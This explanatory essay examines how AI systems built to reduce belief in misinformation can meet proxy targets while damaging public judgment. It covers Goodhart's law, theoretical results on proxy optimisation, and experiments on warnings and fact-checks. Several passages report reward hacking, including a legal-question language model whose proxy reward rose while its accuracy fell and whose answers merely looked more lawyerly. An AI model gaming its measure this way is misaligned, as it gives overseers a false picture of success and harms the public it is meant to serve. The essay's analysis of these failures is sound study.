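# How AI systems built to reduce belief in misinformation can meet their targets and still do harm

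## What the system is asked to do and how its success is measured

A counter-influence system is an AI system that detects, removes, answers or otherwise counters misleading content or campaigns to protect what people believe. Social media companies already run tools that do parts of this work, and some governments want more of it. The builders' goal is a public whose beliefs are accurate and who can still find and correct errors. No instrument measures that directly, so the builders train or judge the system on something they can count. A system can score very well on that measure while the public moves further from the goal.

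Suppose an agency gives such a system a list of 100 claims that independent experts have confirmed are false, and tells it to lower the share of people who believe them. The system may write posts, answer questions and chat with people, and a weekly survey measures how many people still believe the claims. At the start, 30% of the public believes the average claim. A year later 15% does, and the agency reports that it has halved the problem.

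But nobody surveyed belief in true claims. Suppose the messages that worked best were general ones, such as that anyone can fake a photograph, that experts have careers to protect, and that a sensible person withholds belief. Belief in the average true claim might then have dropped from 70% to 45% over the same year. Researchers often measure discernment, meaning how well people tell true claims from false ones, by subtracting belief in false claims from belief in true ones. In this example, discernment fell from 40 points to 30, so the public became worse at telling true from false while the agency's score improved. These figures are invented, but experimenters have looked for this pattern, which is called blanket distrust.

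### The feedback loop

A counter-influence system works in a cycle. It observes what accounts post, how fast a post spreads, who sees it, and sometimes how those people reply. It then removes the post, ranks it lower so that fewer people see it, attaches a warning label, publishes an answer, or talks with someone who believes the post's claim. When a measurement arrives some time later, the system or its operators adjust what they do next.

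One of the fullest published accounts of such a cycle comes from Meta, though it concerns scraping (bots copying user data in bulk) rather than misinformation. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh et al., 2025) describes a system for Instagram and Facebook that uses a suspicious account's features, such as its age and past penalties, to predict how each available action would affect future abuse and ordinary use. The system then takes the action with the best predicted trade-off. Meta logged the results and retrained the models daily. In two-week comparisons with hand-written rules, the system reduced scraping per account by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook. The paper also sketches a longer list of actions for content moderation, from doing nothing or adding a strike to the author's record, through warnings, down-ranking and deletion, to a permanent ban.

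The paper also spells out what such a system optimizes. In its running example, about spam, the system tries to make this total as small as possible:

spam posts + w × legitimate posts blocked

The weight w is the number of spam posts the company would accept to avoid blocking one legitimate post. If w is zero, the best policy is to block everyone. Wilson and colleagues note that, with no limit on the harm it may do, a platform can end all abuse by shutting out all its users. Only the second term therefore keeps the system reasonable, and it covers only the harms that somebody thought to measure.

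Meta had already used this kind of feedback to train its hate-speech classifiers, the programs that sort posts into violating and acceptable. Its *Training AI to detect hate speech in the real world* (2020) introduced a framework that uses live platform metrics as the reward signal. According to Engadget's *Facebook hopes its new AI moderation tools can further counter hate speech*, the company's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, said the framework drew on prevalence rates, which estimate how much of what people see is hate speech.

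A measure can also shape what an organization does when no learning algorithm is involved. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* called the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos the company's "primary metric" for its responsibility work. If a team tries ten versions of a warning label, keeps the two with the best numbers and repeats the process next quarter, it is searching for whatever raises the score. A model in training does this faster and across far more options. Both create optimization pressure, which depends on how hard and how widely they search.

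Most tools now used against misinformation are more modest than the agency's imaginary system. They detect and label misinformation, and people or fixed rules decide what happens next. Wilson and colleagues observe that nearly all earlier research on platform abuse likewise tried to build a better classifier, without addressing what to do with its output. Directly optimizing public belief, with survey answers or measured persuasion as the reward, is so far experimental. Its components exist separately, in systems that learn from exposure or abuse metrics and in surveys that track belief monthly.

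### Three kinds of proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The agency in the example used the flagged-claim belief rate, which is the share of people who say they believe claims that a fact-checker, expert body or classifier has marked as false or misleading.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, has published a real measure of this kind, the *Reality Gap Index*, since June 2025. Each month, the polling firm YouGov shows 1,000 American adults three widely shared false claims, and they answer "True", "False" or "Not Sure" to each. The index is the percentage who believe at least one of the three. NewsGuard presents it partly as a measure of how well countermeasures such as fact checks and chatbot guardrails are working, so it is already a measure of counter-influence systems. The published method mentions no true claims. Respondents who answer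 "False" out of habit, or "Not Sure" all three times, therefore score as well as those who know the facts. The choice of claims also affects the index, which reached its 2025 high of 64% when two especially viral stories dominated the news, according to beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims*.

Platforms and regulators rely more on the exposure count, the number or share of content views that go to material classed as misinformation. A consortium of fact-checkers and academics measured it in the European Union in spring and October 2025. For the second round, Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) gathered about 3.3 million posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The consortium found most of them by searching for keywords on five contested topics, including health and migration. It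 then drew 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views, and professional fact-checkers judged each one. They found that about 25% of the TikTok sample was false or misleading, compared with about 1% of the LinkedIn sample.

Every quarter, YouTube estimates the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, it takes a sample of views and sends the videos to reviewers. The rate for the last quarter of 2020 was 0.16–0.18%, while Science Feedback's figure for YouTube in October 2025 was about 12%. Besides being five years apart, the figures measure different things. YouTube counted breaches of its own policies across the whole site, while Science Feedback counted misleading posts among those on topics where it expected to find them. The roughly 70-fold gap shows how much an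 exposure count depends on who defines the category and chooses the sample. YouTube warned that its rate may rise temporarily after a policy change because more videos count as violations. No version of the count measures belief, since a view counts the same whether the viewer believed the video or laughed at it.

The trust score is either a poll of how much people trust a source or institution, or a rating organization's grade of how trustworthy a source is. Polled trust can change a lot in two years. USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026) reported that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies' information fell from 18% to 11% between 2024 and 2026, the largest drop among 15 sources. AP-NORC (2026), the polling centre that ran the survey with USAFacts, found that the share with at least a moderate amount of trust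 rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The 2026 round, published as AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August.

A presidential election fell between the two polls. Supporters of both parties were judging the same agencies over the same two years, so it is hard to explain both shifts in trust as responses to changes in the agencies' accuracy. A trust score of this kind doesn't measure whether the source deserves the trust, so a system could raise it by making agencies more reliable or by making people less inclined to question them.

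In practice, exposure is the most common measure, probably because views are easier to count than beliefs. *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators*, by the Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab, compares six frameworks for assessing the impact of disinformation. All six cover reach, but they discuss psychological effects only briefly and conceptually, with no clear method for measuring them. Most assess only the damage that a hostile campaign does. EU DisinfoLab calls the evaluation of countermeasures a "major gap", and an operator would need that evaluation to learn whether its system had improved anyone's beliefs.

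### Goodhart's law

The general problem is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he said that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". This means that a number that has tracked something well tends to stop tracking it once people use the number as a target.

In the agency's case, we can assume that before the system existed, most people who rejected the 100 claims were well informed, so a low belief rate was a fair sign of good judgment. The system then lowered the rate in ways that had nothing to do with being well informed, and a low rate was no longer a fair sign of good judgment.

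*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The paper separates four mechanisms that can produce this collapse. It also argues that the size of the problem depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, and that AI therefore makes it more pressing. A system that tested thousands of messages against NewsGuard's index and kept the most effective ones would optimize for the index far more strongly than a researcher who glances at it once a month.

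### The demand for such systems

Governments are asking for more than labels. On 22 September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that he had asked security chiefs to begin work on a National Centre for Information Defence, "to detect, attribute and disrupt" information attacks by hostile states. France has had a comparable agency, Viginum, since 2021. In *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026), Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, points out that Viginum has no explicit mandate to disrupt attacks, and that Burnham's language suggests a more active role for the British centre.

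Burnham did not specify what disruption would involve or which legal powers it would use. It was also unclear whether the centre would be a unit inside the Cabinet Office or an agency answerable to Parliament. Two months later, on 19 November, the remit was still undefined, according to Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026), a briefing from a civil-society group that tracks influence operations. Presumably, the measure of success was undefined too.

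The announcement does not commit the centre to an AI system that optimizes what Britons believe, but the pressure to automate is clear. Martin cites a *New York Times* report that state-linked actors in Iran and China and a private Israeli firm have begun running influence campaigns with largely autonomous AI. Alliance4Europe argues that defenders already detect influence campaigns well enough but react too slowly. Around Sweden's 2026 election, for example, the platform X took six days to remove one operation's videos, and by then their audience had peaked.

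Many in Parliament welcomed the plan. The Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) had recommended such a centre in March, and one of its members, Richard Foord, asked for a public-facing body established in statute and accountable to Parliament. Markovic (2026) reports in *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine* that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science and Technology Committee, also welcomed the plan but objected that it does not address domestic misinformation.

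Critics fear the reverse, and Nigel Farage, the leader of the Reform party, called the centre a "Ministry of Truth" within hours. Pryce (2026), in *It's the Networks, Stupid*, says there is no evidence for this charge because nobody has settled the centre's scope and powers. That is fair, but the same vagueness makes it hard for the government to prove Farage wrong. Hurfurt (2026), in *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, makes a better argument, based on precedent. During the pandemic the public heard that the 77th Brigade, the army's information-warfare unit, was looking abroad, but Hurfurt cites its record as a case of mission creep into domestic speech. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, has said that the government is "not interested in policing domestic political dissent". Even a supporter like Nina Jankowicz, who led a short-lived American counterpart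 in 2022, faults Burnham for not saying what the centre won't do. In *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, Jankowicz (2026) writes that the speech left people to imagine what its three verbs meant.

### Failure with honest operators

The censorship objection is about human capture, in which people take over a system to serve their own ends. The usual remedies address that danger by making it harder for a minister to use the centre against the opposition. Pryce wants transparent lines of accountability and parliamentary scrutiny, and Alliance4Europe wants the centre to act against fake accounts and cloned websites but leave opinions alone.

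They would not have helped the agency with its 100 claims, because its staff were honest, its list was correct, and no politician interfered. A parliamentary committee reviewing the agency's records would have found an accurate list and a falling belief rate. The harm came from how success was measured. Of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, only one needs another party with goals of its own; the other three can operate when everyone involved wants the same good outcome.

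Meta's scraping system shows a mild form of this problem. Its reward included a term for lost user activity, but none specific to Instagram's mobile website, where the system unintentionally began to restrict legitimate users too heavily. After engineers added the missing measure, activity on the mobile site rose by 68% from one week to another, while scraping fell by 12%. Wilson and colleagues compared before with after and had no control group, so the exact sizes of these changes are somewhat uncertain. They also report that "power users", legitimate people whose heavy use looks automated, remained exposed because they are so few that treating them badly barely changes the overall figures. People who hold a correct but unpopular view could easily be in the same position.

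The engineers were able to notice and repair the fault because lost activity shows up in a company's own logs within days. But a fall in belief in true claims shows up only if someone also asks people about true claims.

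## Why a good measure can fail when it is optimized

The agency's flagged-claim belief rate was a fair sign of good judgment until a system began to lower it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways a measure can fail when it is optimized, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. All four can affect the belief rate, though some do much more damage than others.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Every inexact measure contains some noise, so picking the top scorer partly selects for luck. Suppose the agency tests 1,000 messages, each on a small group of people. The messages' real effects on belief vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and sampling error adds noise of the same size. If both follow a bell curve, a message that appears to cut belief by 8 points will on average have cut it by only 4. That is less than the agency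 expected, but still better than a randomly chosen message would do on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. Towns where 20% of people believe the flagged claims may well be better informed than towns where 30% do. But if no town has ever had a rate of 1%, that pattern is a poor guide to how well informed such a town would be. Its rate might be that low because people there believe very little of anything.

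In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose that people who read widely tend to reject the flagged claims, along with many falsehoods that nobody has flagged. If the system sends everyone the answers to the 100 claims, the belief rate falls, but people don't read more widely. Manheim and Garrabrant call the purest version metric manipulation, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades without teaching them anything.

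Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with different aims. A propagandist who knows the list can reword a claim until it no longer matches. If the agency pays a contractor for each point of decline, the contractor can lobby to add rumours that were already dying out. The contractor's trick is a cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the reward.

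### When more optimization is useless or harmful

The regressional case ended in mild disappointment, and it takes some mathematics to see when the same kind of error does real harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, imagine a large set of options, which for the agency might be messages or whole strategies. Each option has a true value G, the goal, which nobody can compute, and a score M, the measure, which somebody can. The discrepancy between them is ξ (the Greek letter xi), so that:

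M = G + ξ

For the agency, M is how much an option lowers the belief rate, and G is how much it improves the public's judgment, on a comparable scale. The discrepancy ξ is the part of the score that does not reflect judgment.

In this model, optimizing means keeping only the options whose scores are in some top fraction, then shrinking that fraction. M and G may be closely correlated across all the options. For example, the correlation is about 0.89 if ξ is independent of G and has half its standard deviation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how the correlation changes among the options that are kept. They call it weak Goodhart when the correlation falls to zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong Goodhart when it turns negative, which makes further optimization harmful.

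The outcome depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly very large discrepancies become rare. Under a bell curve, they become rare extremely fast. An option with an outstanding score then probably combines a good G with a moderately favourable ξ, because an error large enough to produce that score alone almost never occurs. The correlation still drifts towards zero, but very slowly. Under a distribution with a much heavier tail, such as a power law, extreme errors are common enough to fill the top of the ranking.

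Heavy tails make the measure useless, and they can also make it harmful. Under a power law, discrepancies that exceed some level exceed it on average by an amount proportional to that level. Suppose the proportion is one half, G runs from 0 to 1, and the agency keeps only options that score above 3. An option with a G of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 2 to qualify. Those that qualify have an average discrepancy of 3, and so an average score of 4. An option with a G of 0 needs a discrepancy of at least 3, and those that qualify have an average score of 4.5. Among the options the agency keeps, the worst have the highest scores on average. As the agency becomes more selective, the expected value of G first rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection.

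El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective one can safely be. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail and the overall correlation is 0.9, keeping fewer than about 49% of the options can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. For a bell curve, their formula allows far stricter selection. At a correlation of 0.99, the score stays informative until one is choosing roughly the best option in 50 billion.

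El-Mhamdi and Hoang add a small simulation that resembles a counter-influence system in that the algorithm changes the person it serves. A program recommends items to a user for 100 rounds. The user has a fixed underlying taste but also drifts towards whatever the program has already shown. The score used to choose among 100,000 versions of the program underestimates this drift. The score had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, which most evaluators would welcome. Yet the top-scoring version had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best version available had 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right, since they chose the score's error themselves.

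### When the errors depend on the goal

Most of these results assume that ξ is independent of G, which is hard to accept for public belief. A message that spreads general distrust lowers the belief rate by damaging people's judgment, so a large discrepancy comes with a low G.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and examine what happens to the goal itself as well as the correlation. In the benign form, the correlation fades as optimization continues, but the goal still rises towards its maximum. In the weak form, the goal stays below its maximum. In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum, which is a stricter condition than the negative correlation used to define the strong form in the 2024 paper.

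Their first case is reassuring. If G and ξ both follow bell curves (jointly, in the technical sense) and G varies more than ξ, the result is benign whether or not the two are related. The expected goal rises in proportion to the score that the agency demands, and the coefficient is:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ, and c is their covariance, which is negative if large errors go with low values of the goal. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the goal rises by 0.8 points for each extra point of score.

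However, the condition that G varies more than ξ is important. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the coefficient is −0.25, so each further point of score lowers the goal by a quarter of a point, even with no heavy tails. Thin-tailed errors can therefore do harm if they are large and concentrated where the goal is low. This would be the case if the belief rate fell mainly because people became more distrustful in general.

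In their other case, the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be large where G is small. Optimization then drives the goal to its minimum, whereas with independent errors and comparable tails it would only have fallen back to its starting average. The goal falls faster when the tail of ξ is lighter, the opposite of what the independent results suggest. Majka and El-Mhamdi built this example to be solvable, so it proves that dependence can have such effects but doesn't show how common they are.

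### When the measure leaves something out

One obvious cause of ξ is that a simple score gives the same mark to things that differ in ways people care about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls this loss of detail compression and gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that earn the same reward. The belief rate has the same fault because it gives habitual doubters and well-informed people the same score.

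*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that optimizes a score covering only some of the attributes of the world that people value. All the attributes compete for limited resources, such as an audience's attention. The paper's first theorem is that, if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value.

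To prove this, suppose the machine has finished optimizing and an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The machine could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the score includes. This would improve its score, so it could not have finished.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- People always prefer more of each attribute.
- More of any attribute uses up more of the shared resources.
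- The score rises with every attribute it covers, and nobody changes it along the way.
- The machine optimizes the score completely.

In a numerical example, the agency's public has three attributes: disbelief in flagged falsehoods, belief in truths, and diversity of opinion. None can fall below zero, and the public's welfare is their sum. Their squares can add up to at most 99, a limit chosen to keep the numbers whole. The content-recommendation example in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell has a limit of the same form. The system is scored only on disbelief, and it lowers the other two attributes equally as needed to raise that score.

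| Disbelief in falsehoods (the score) | Belief in truths | Diversity of opinion | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 9.95 | 0 | 0 | 9.95 |

The first step is worthwhile, because disbelief gains 6 points while the other attributes lose a total of 4. In the next step, disbelief gains 2 points and the others again lose 4. In the last, disbelief gains less than 1 point and the others lose 6. Welfare peaks at about 17.2, when all three attributes are equal, but the score keeps rising long after that. An evaluator who studied the system only during its first year might honestly report that it worked.

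The damage in this example is limited because nothing can fall below zero. The second theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell covers cases where the damage has no limit. It applies, roughly, when any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, complete optimization pushes welfare below any given level.

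The shared limit is the weakest point in applying this to misinformation. In the table the public starts with no slack, so every gain in disbelief brings a loss elsewhere. A real public probably has some slack. For instance, a lesson in checking sources might help people both reject falsehoods and accept truths. The theorem still applies in the long run, because gains without losses eventually run out, but the agency can't use it to predict when. The score also gives the system no reason to prefer these gains to ones that bring losses.

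Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion by assuming that the agent has a limited amount of effort and responds partly to its score and partly to what its designers really want. Like a pure optimizer, this agent puts too little effort into the qualities that the score omits, but it doesn't necessarily abandon them. Wang and Huang adapt their model from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that an employer can easily measure. A chatbot that had already learned some honesty before the agency began optimizing it would fit this model better than the model of a pure optimizer.

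### How often the true reward falls

Theorems of this kind show what can happen under stated assumptions. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to measure how often it does happen in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids to cross and cliffs to avoid. For each world they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies closer to the true reward or further from it.

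They varied the optimization pressure by changing how strictly the program had to follow the proxy, from nearly random behaviour to always choosing the action that scored highest on the proxy. They scaled the true reward to run from 0 to 1. The "normalised drop height" was the highest true reward at any level of pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. A drop meant that the program had passed a peak and become worse at the real task while it got better at the proxy. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a drop.

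The team explains this geometrically, treating every possible way of behaving as a point in a many-sided solid. The proxy increases in one direction and the true reward in another, with less than a right angle between them, so in the interior a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But when the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Further optimization brings the path to more faces. For the agency, one such face might be the point at which it has already reached everyone whom good evidence can persuade, so that any further fall in the belief rate would have to come from something other than good evidence.

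Proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger drops, but distance accounted for only about 8% of the variation. Programs that gave less weight to future rewards had slightly smaller drops. The number of situations in the simulated world made no significant difference, so the effect doesn't obviously fade in larger worlds. The 19.3% figure shows that a drop is common but not inevitable. It depends on which worlds and proxies the team sampled, so it can't be taken as the odds for a real counter-influence system.

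A recent case with a language model was much worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained on legal questions with a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on separate test questions fell from 50% to 33%. Of 320 questions used to compare the model before and after training, it got 141 right before training and wrong afterwards, and it improved on only 4. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon. This made them look more like a lawyer's work, so anyone judging them by appearance would have thought the training was going well.

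### Which safety conditions public belief could meet

Some errors in a measure are harmless however hard anyone optimizes it. If the agency's survey understated every belief rate by 5 points, the agency would still rank its messages correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues more generally that a single score can be a perfect guide for a task if it puts the options in the right order. Problems arise when the score omits or misjudges something and the optimizer can exploit the mistake. The belief rate does omit something, so its safety has to depend on other conditions. In theory, these could be light optimization pressure, thin-tailed error, or the absence of any trade-off between what the score covers and what it omits.

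Light pressure is the condition that operators control most directly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models very capable systems that pursue a fixed measure of outcomes. In the model, fully optimizing such a measure tends to end in catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. This result rests on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals little or nothing about most others. But the paper also proves Goldilocks' Law, which states that even with very little information from the designers, some proxy and some limited amount of pressure together do better than an uninformed policy. The proof does not show how to find that amount.

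Operators can hold a system back, for example by stopping its training early, but they give up some performance. They also lose part of what made an AI system attractive, its ability to search faster and more widely than people can. Regulators should not count on this restraint to last.

Some evidence supports thin-tailed error, but it comes from the grades given to chatbot answers, which are very different from public opinion. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is thin-tailed and independent of the true value, optimization can raise the true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a system can earn an enormous score and be no more useful than before training. They also examined two reward models, the programs that grade a chatbot's answers during training. The grades mostly looked thin-tailed, although one test was ambiguous.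 But they add that in practice the error is probably not independent of the true value.

Sampling error in a belief rate is easy to judge, because it roughly follows a bell curve and shrinks as the survey grows. The rest of the discrepancy is harder to judge. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain that it could have a heavy tail even though the score has a ceiling, which exists because the belief rate can't fall below zero. If M has a ceiling and ξ is very large, then G must be very low. The risk therefore depends on how bad the public's judgment could get while the belief rate still looked excellent. They describe this part of their argument as speculative. They also suspect that feedback loops produce heavy tails, and public opinion has many feedback loops, because people repeat what they hear and react to what others seem to believe.

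The remaining possibility is that the score and the omitted attributes don't compete, which is plausible for narrow corrections. Telling people that a photograph of a flood is ten years old needn't make them doubt the weather forecast. But a general warning that the internet is full of lies may make people less willing to believe anything they read there. The agency's system would find both kinds of message and keep whichever lowered the belief rate with fewer resources. Researchers can test this trade-off directly, unlike the tail of ξ, by giving people a warning about misinformation and then asking what they believe about both true and false headlines.

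## Lowering belief in false claims by lowering belief in everything

Experimenters have run this test many times, with warnings, fact-checks and games. If belief in the false headlines falls, people may have become better at spotting falsehoods or just more inclined to reject whatever they read.

### Ability and caution

Psychologists use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell one kind of thing from another when the evidence is unclear, to test whether people believe fewer false claims because their judgment has improved or because they have become more cautious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) apply it to headlines in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. A reader accepts a headline if it seems plausible enough to pass a threshold. True headlines seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap,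 so wherever the threshold is, the reader accepts some false headlines and rejects some true ones. Better judgment increases the difference in plausibility between true and false headlines. Greater caution raises the threshold, so the reader rejects more of both.

Researchers can estimate ability and caution from two numbers: H, the share of true claims that people accept, and F, the share of false claims that they accept. If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of claim, then:

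d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people tell true claims from false ones, and a value of zero means they are guessing. The criterion, c, measures response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject claims. A positive c means people lean towards rejection.

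Suppose people accept 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Since z(60%) is 0.25 and z(30%) is −0.52, d′ is about 0.78. The agency now wants to cut acceptance of false claims to 10%, and z(10%) is −1.28. If people get no better at telling true claims from false ones, z(H) has to fall to −0.50, so they accept only about 31% of true claims. To accept only 10% of false claims and still accept 60% of true ones, they would need a d′ of about 1.53, almost twice what they started with.

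The last column of this table counts the mistakes people make over 100 items, of which 95 are true and 5 are false.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c | Mistakes per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 39.5 |
| More caution, same ability | 31% | 10% | 0.78 | 0.89 | about 66 |
| More ability | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 38.5 |

The agency's score is the same in the last two rows because belief in false claims has fallen by two thirds in both. But the cautious public wrongly rejects about 66 true items, up from 38, and accepts one fewer false item.

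Caution is also easier to produce than better judgment. A single general message can raise people's threshold for believing any claim, but they need evidence or practice to get better at telling true claims from false ones. A system can therefore easily sacrifice belief in true claims if its score omits it, as we would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

These formulas also describe the agency's invented results more exactly. Belief in false claims fell from 30% to 15%, and belief in true ones fell from 70% to 45%. Sensitivity fell only from 1.05 to 0.91, while c rose from 0 to 0.58. Caution alone would have lowered belief in true claims to about 50%, so roughly 5 points of the fall came from poorer judgment and the other 20 from caution. The discernment measure that some researchers propose as a replacement target subtracts one belief rate from the other, so it mixes the effects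 of judgment and caution.

Signal detection theory has its own limitation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that response bias can change because people demand more evidence, or because every headline now seems less plausible to them. The acceptance rates would be the same in both cases.

### Why rare falsehoods make caution expensive

The figures in this illustration come from *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022). Acerbi and his colleagues reviewed measurements of what people read online in the United States and Europe, and settled on about 5% as the share of misinformation in the news people see. They took acceptance rates of roughly 60% for true news and 30% for fake news from experiments on how people judge headlines.

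They then simulated 1,000 people, each with 1,000 chances to come across a news item. As in real life, a few read a great deal and most read little. The simulation produced a "global information score", the number of reliable items people accept minus the number of false items they accept, per 100 items seen. At the starting values, the score is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30 = 55.5.

An intervention that ended all belief in misinformation would add only 1.5 to this score. Each percentage point of extra acceptance of reliable news adds 0.95, so raising that acceptance by about 1.6 points, from 60% to 61.6%, would improve the score as much. If 10% of news were misinformation, it would take an increase of about 3.3 points to match the effect of ending all belief in misinformation.

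The paper gives slightly lower figures. It equates a one-point gain with wiping out belief in misinformation at 5% prevalence, and finds a three-point gain more effective than wiping it out at 10%. This is probably because its simulation draws each person's acceptance rate from a bell curve cut off at zero, so when the average is set to zero, people still accept about 8% of misinformation. Accounting for that, the break-even gains are about 1.2 and 2.4 points, which fits the published results. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

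Acerbi and colleagues also tried less favourable assumptions. Even when people began by accepting 90% of misinformation, reducing this to zero did only as much good as a four-point gain in acceptance of reliable news. In another version, each false item a person accepted made them less likely to accept reliable news. A one-point gain in acceptance of reliable news still did more good than eliminating belief in misinformation, even when this effect was 100 times as strong as the protection reliable news gave against falsehoods.

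The simulation compares hypothetical interventions, and nobody has shown that raising acceptance of reliable news by a point or two is easy. It also assumes a low share of misinformation. The measurements behind the 5% mostly classify whole news sources, leave out personal posts, group chats and memes, and come from rich countries. If the share were 25%, as Science Feedback found in its TikTok sample, acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by 10 points to break even, which would be hard for any campaign to achieve.

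Another weakness is that the score counts every item equally. Acerbi and colleagues answer that a reliable report could counter each false one, and that accepting the report would do as much good as accepting the falsehood does harm. This is only partly convincing. A report that debunks a poisonous cure may do a lot of good, but most reliable news doesn't counter any particular falsehood. The score also rewards gullibility, since a public that believed everything it read would score 90.

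Even so, the added caution is hard to justify in the earlier illustration, where the cautious public's information score would drop from 55.5 to about 29. The change would reduce the total harm from mistakes only if accepting a false claim did about 28 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. Some false claims may well be that harmful, such as a rumour that keeps people from leaving a flooded town, but the average item on a list of 100 is much less likely to be. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the change would reduce total harm only if false claims made up about 59% of what people read.

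### What warnings and fact-checks do

Real interventions are much weaker than this illustration. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested six of them on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts contained a fact-check, advice on judging news, or a news story about the spread of misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated three true and two false statements on a scale from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate").

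The team tested a standard version of each intervention and one that they hoped would create less distrust. The fact-check stressed either who had made the claim or just the claim itself. The advice covered either fake news or biased news. Both versions of the news story described misinformation as a threat, but one added that it is fairly rare.

The table shows the results for the 2,008 Americans, in points on the four-point scale.

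| Intervention | Change in belief in false statements | Change in belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing the source | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check stressing the claim | −0.37 | no significant change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | no significant change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | no significant change | −0.10 |
| News story about misinformation, without context | −0.14 | −0.13 |
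| News story about misinformation, with context | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Four of the six interventions made Americans more doubtful of true statements, although the result for the bias tips was borderline. Belief in true statements fell slightly, by 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. One standard deviation is the typical distance between a person's score and the average. The fact-checks lowered belief in false statements by more than 0.4 standard deviations.

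In Poland, four interventions lowered belief in true statements by 0.13 to 0.16 points. Only the fact-checks clearly lowered belief in false ones, so the bias tips and both kinds of news story did harm without clear benefit. The effects in Hong Kong were mostly in the same direction, but none were statistically significant. Hoes and colleagues write in their abstract that all the interventions reduced belief in false information, a stronger claim than the results for each country support.

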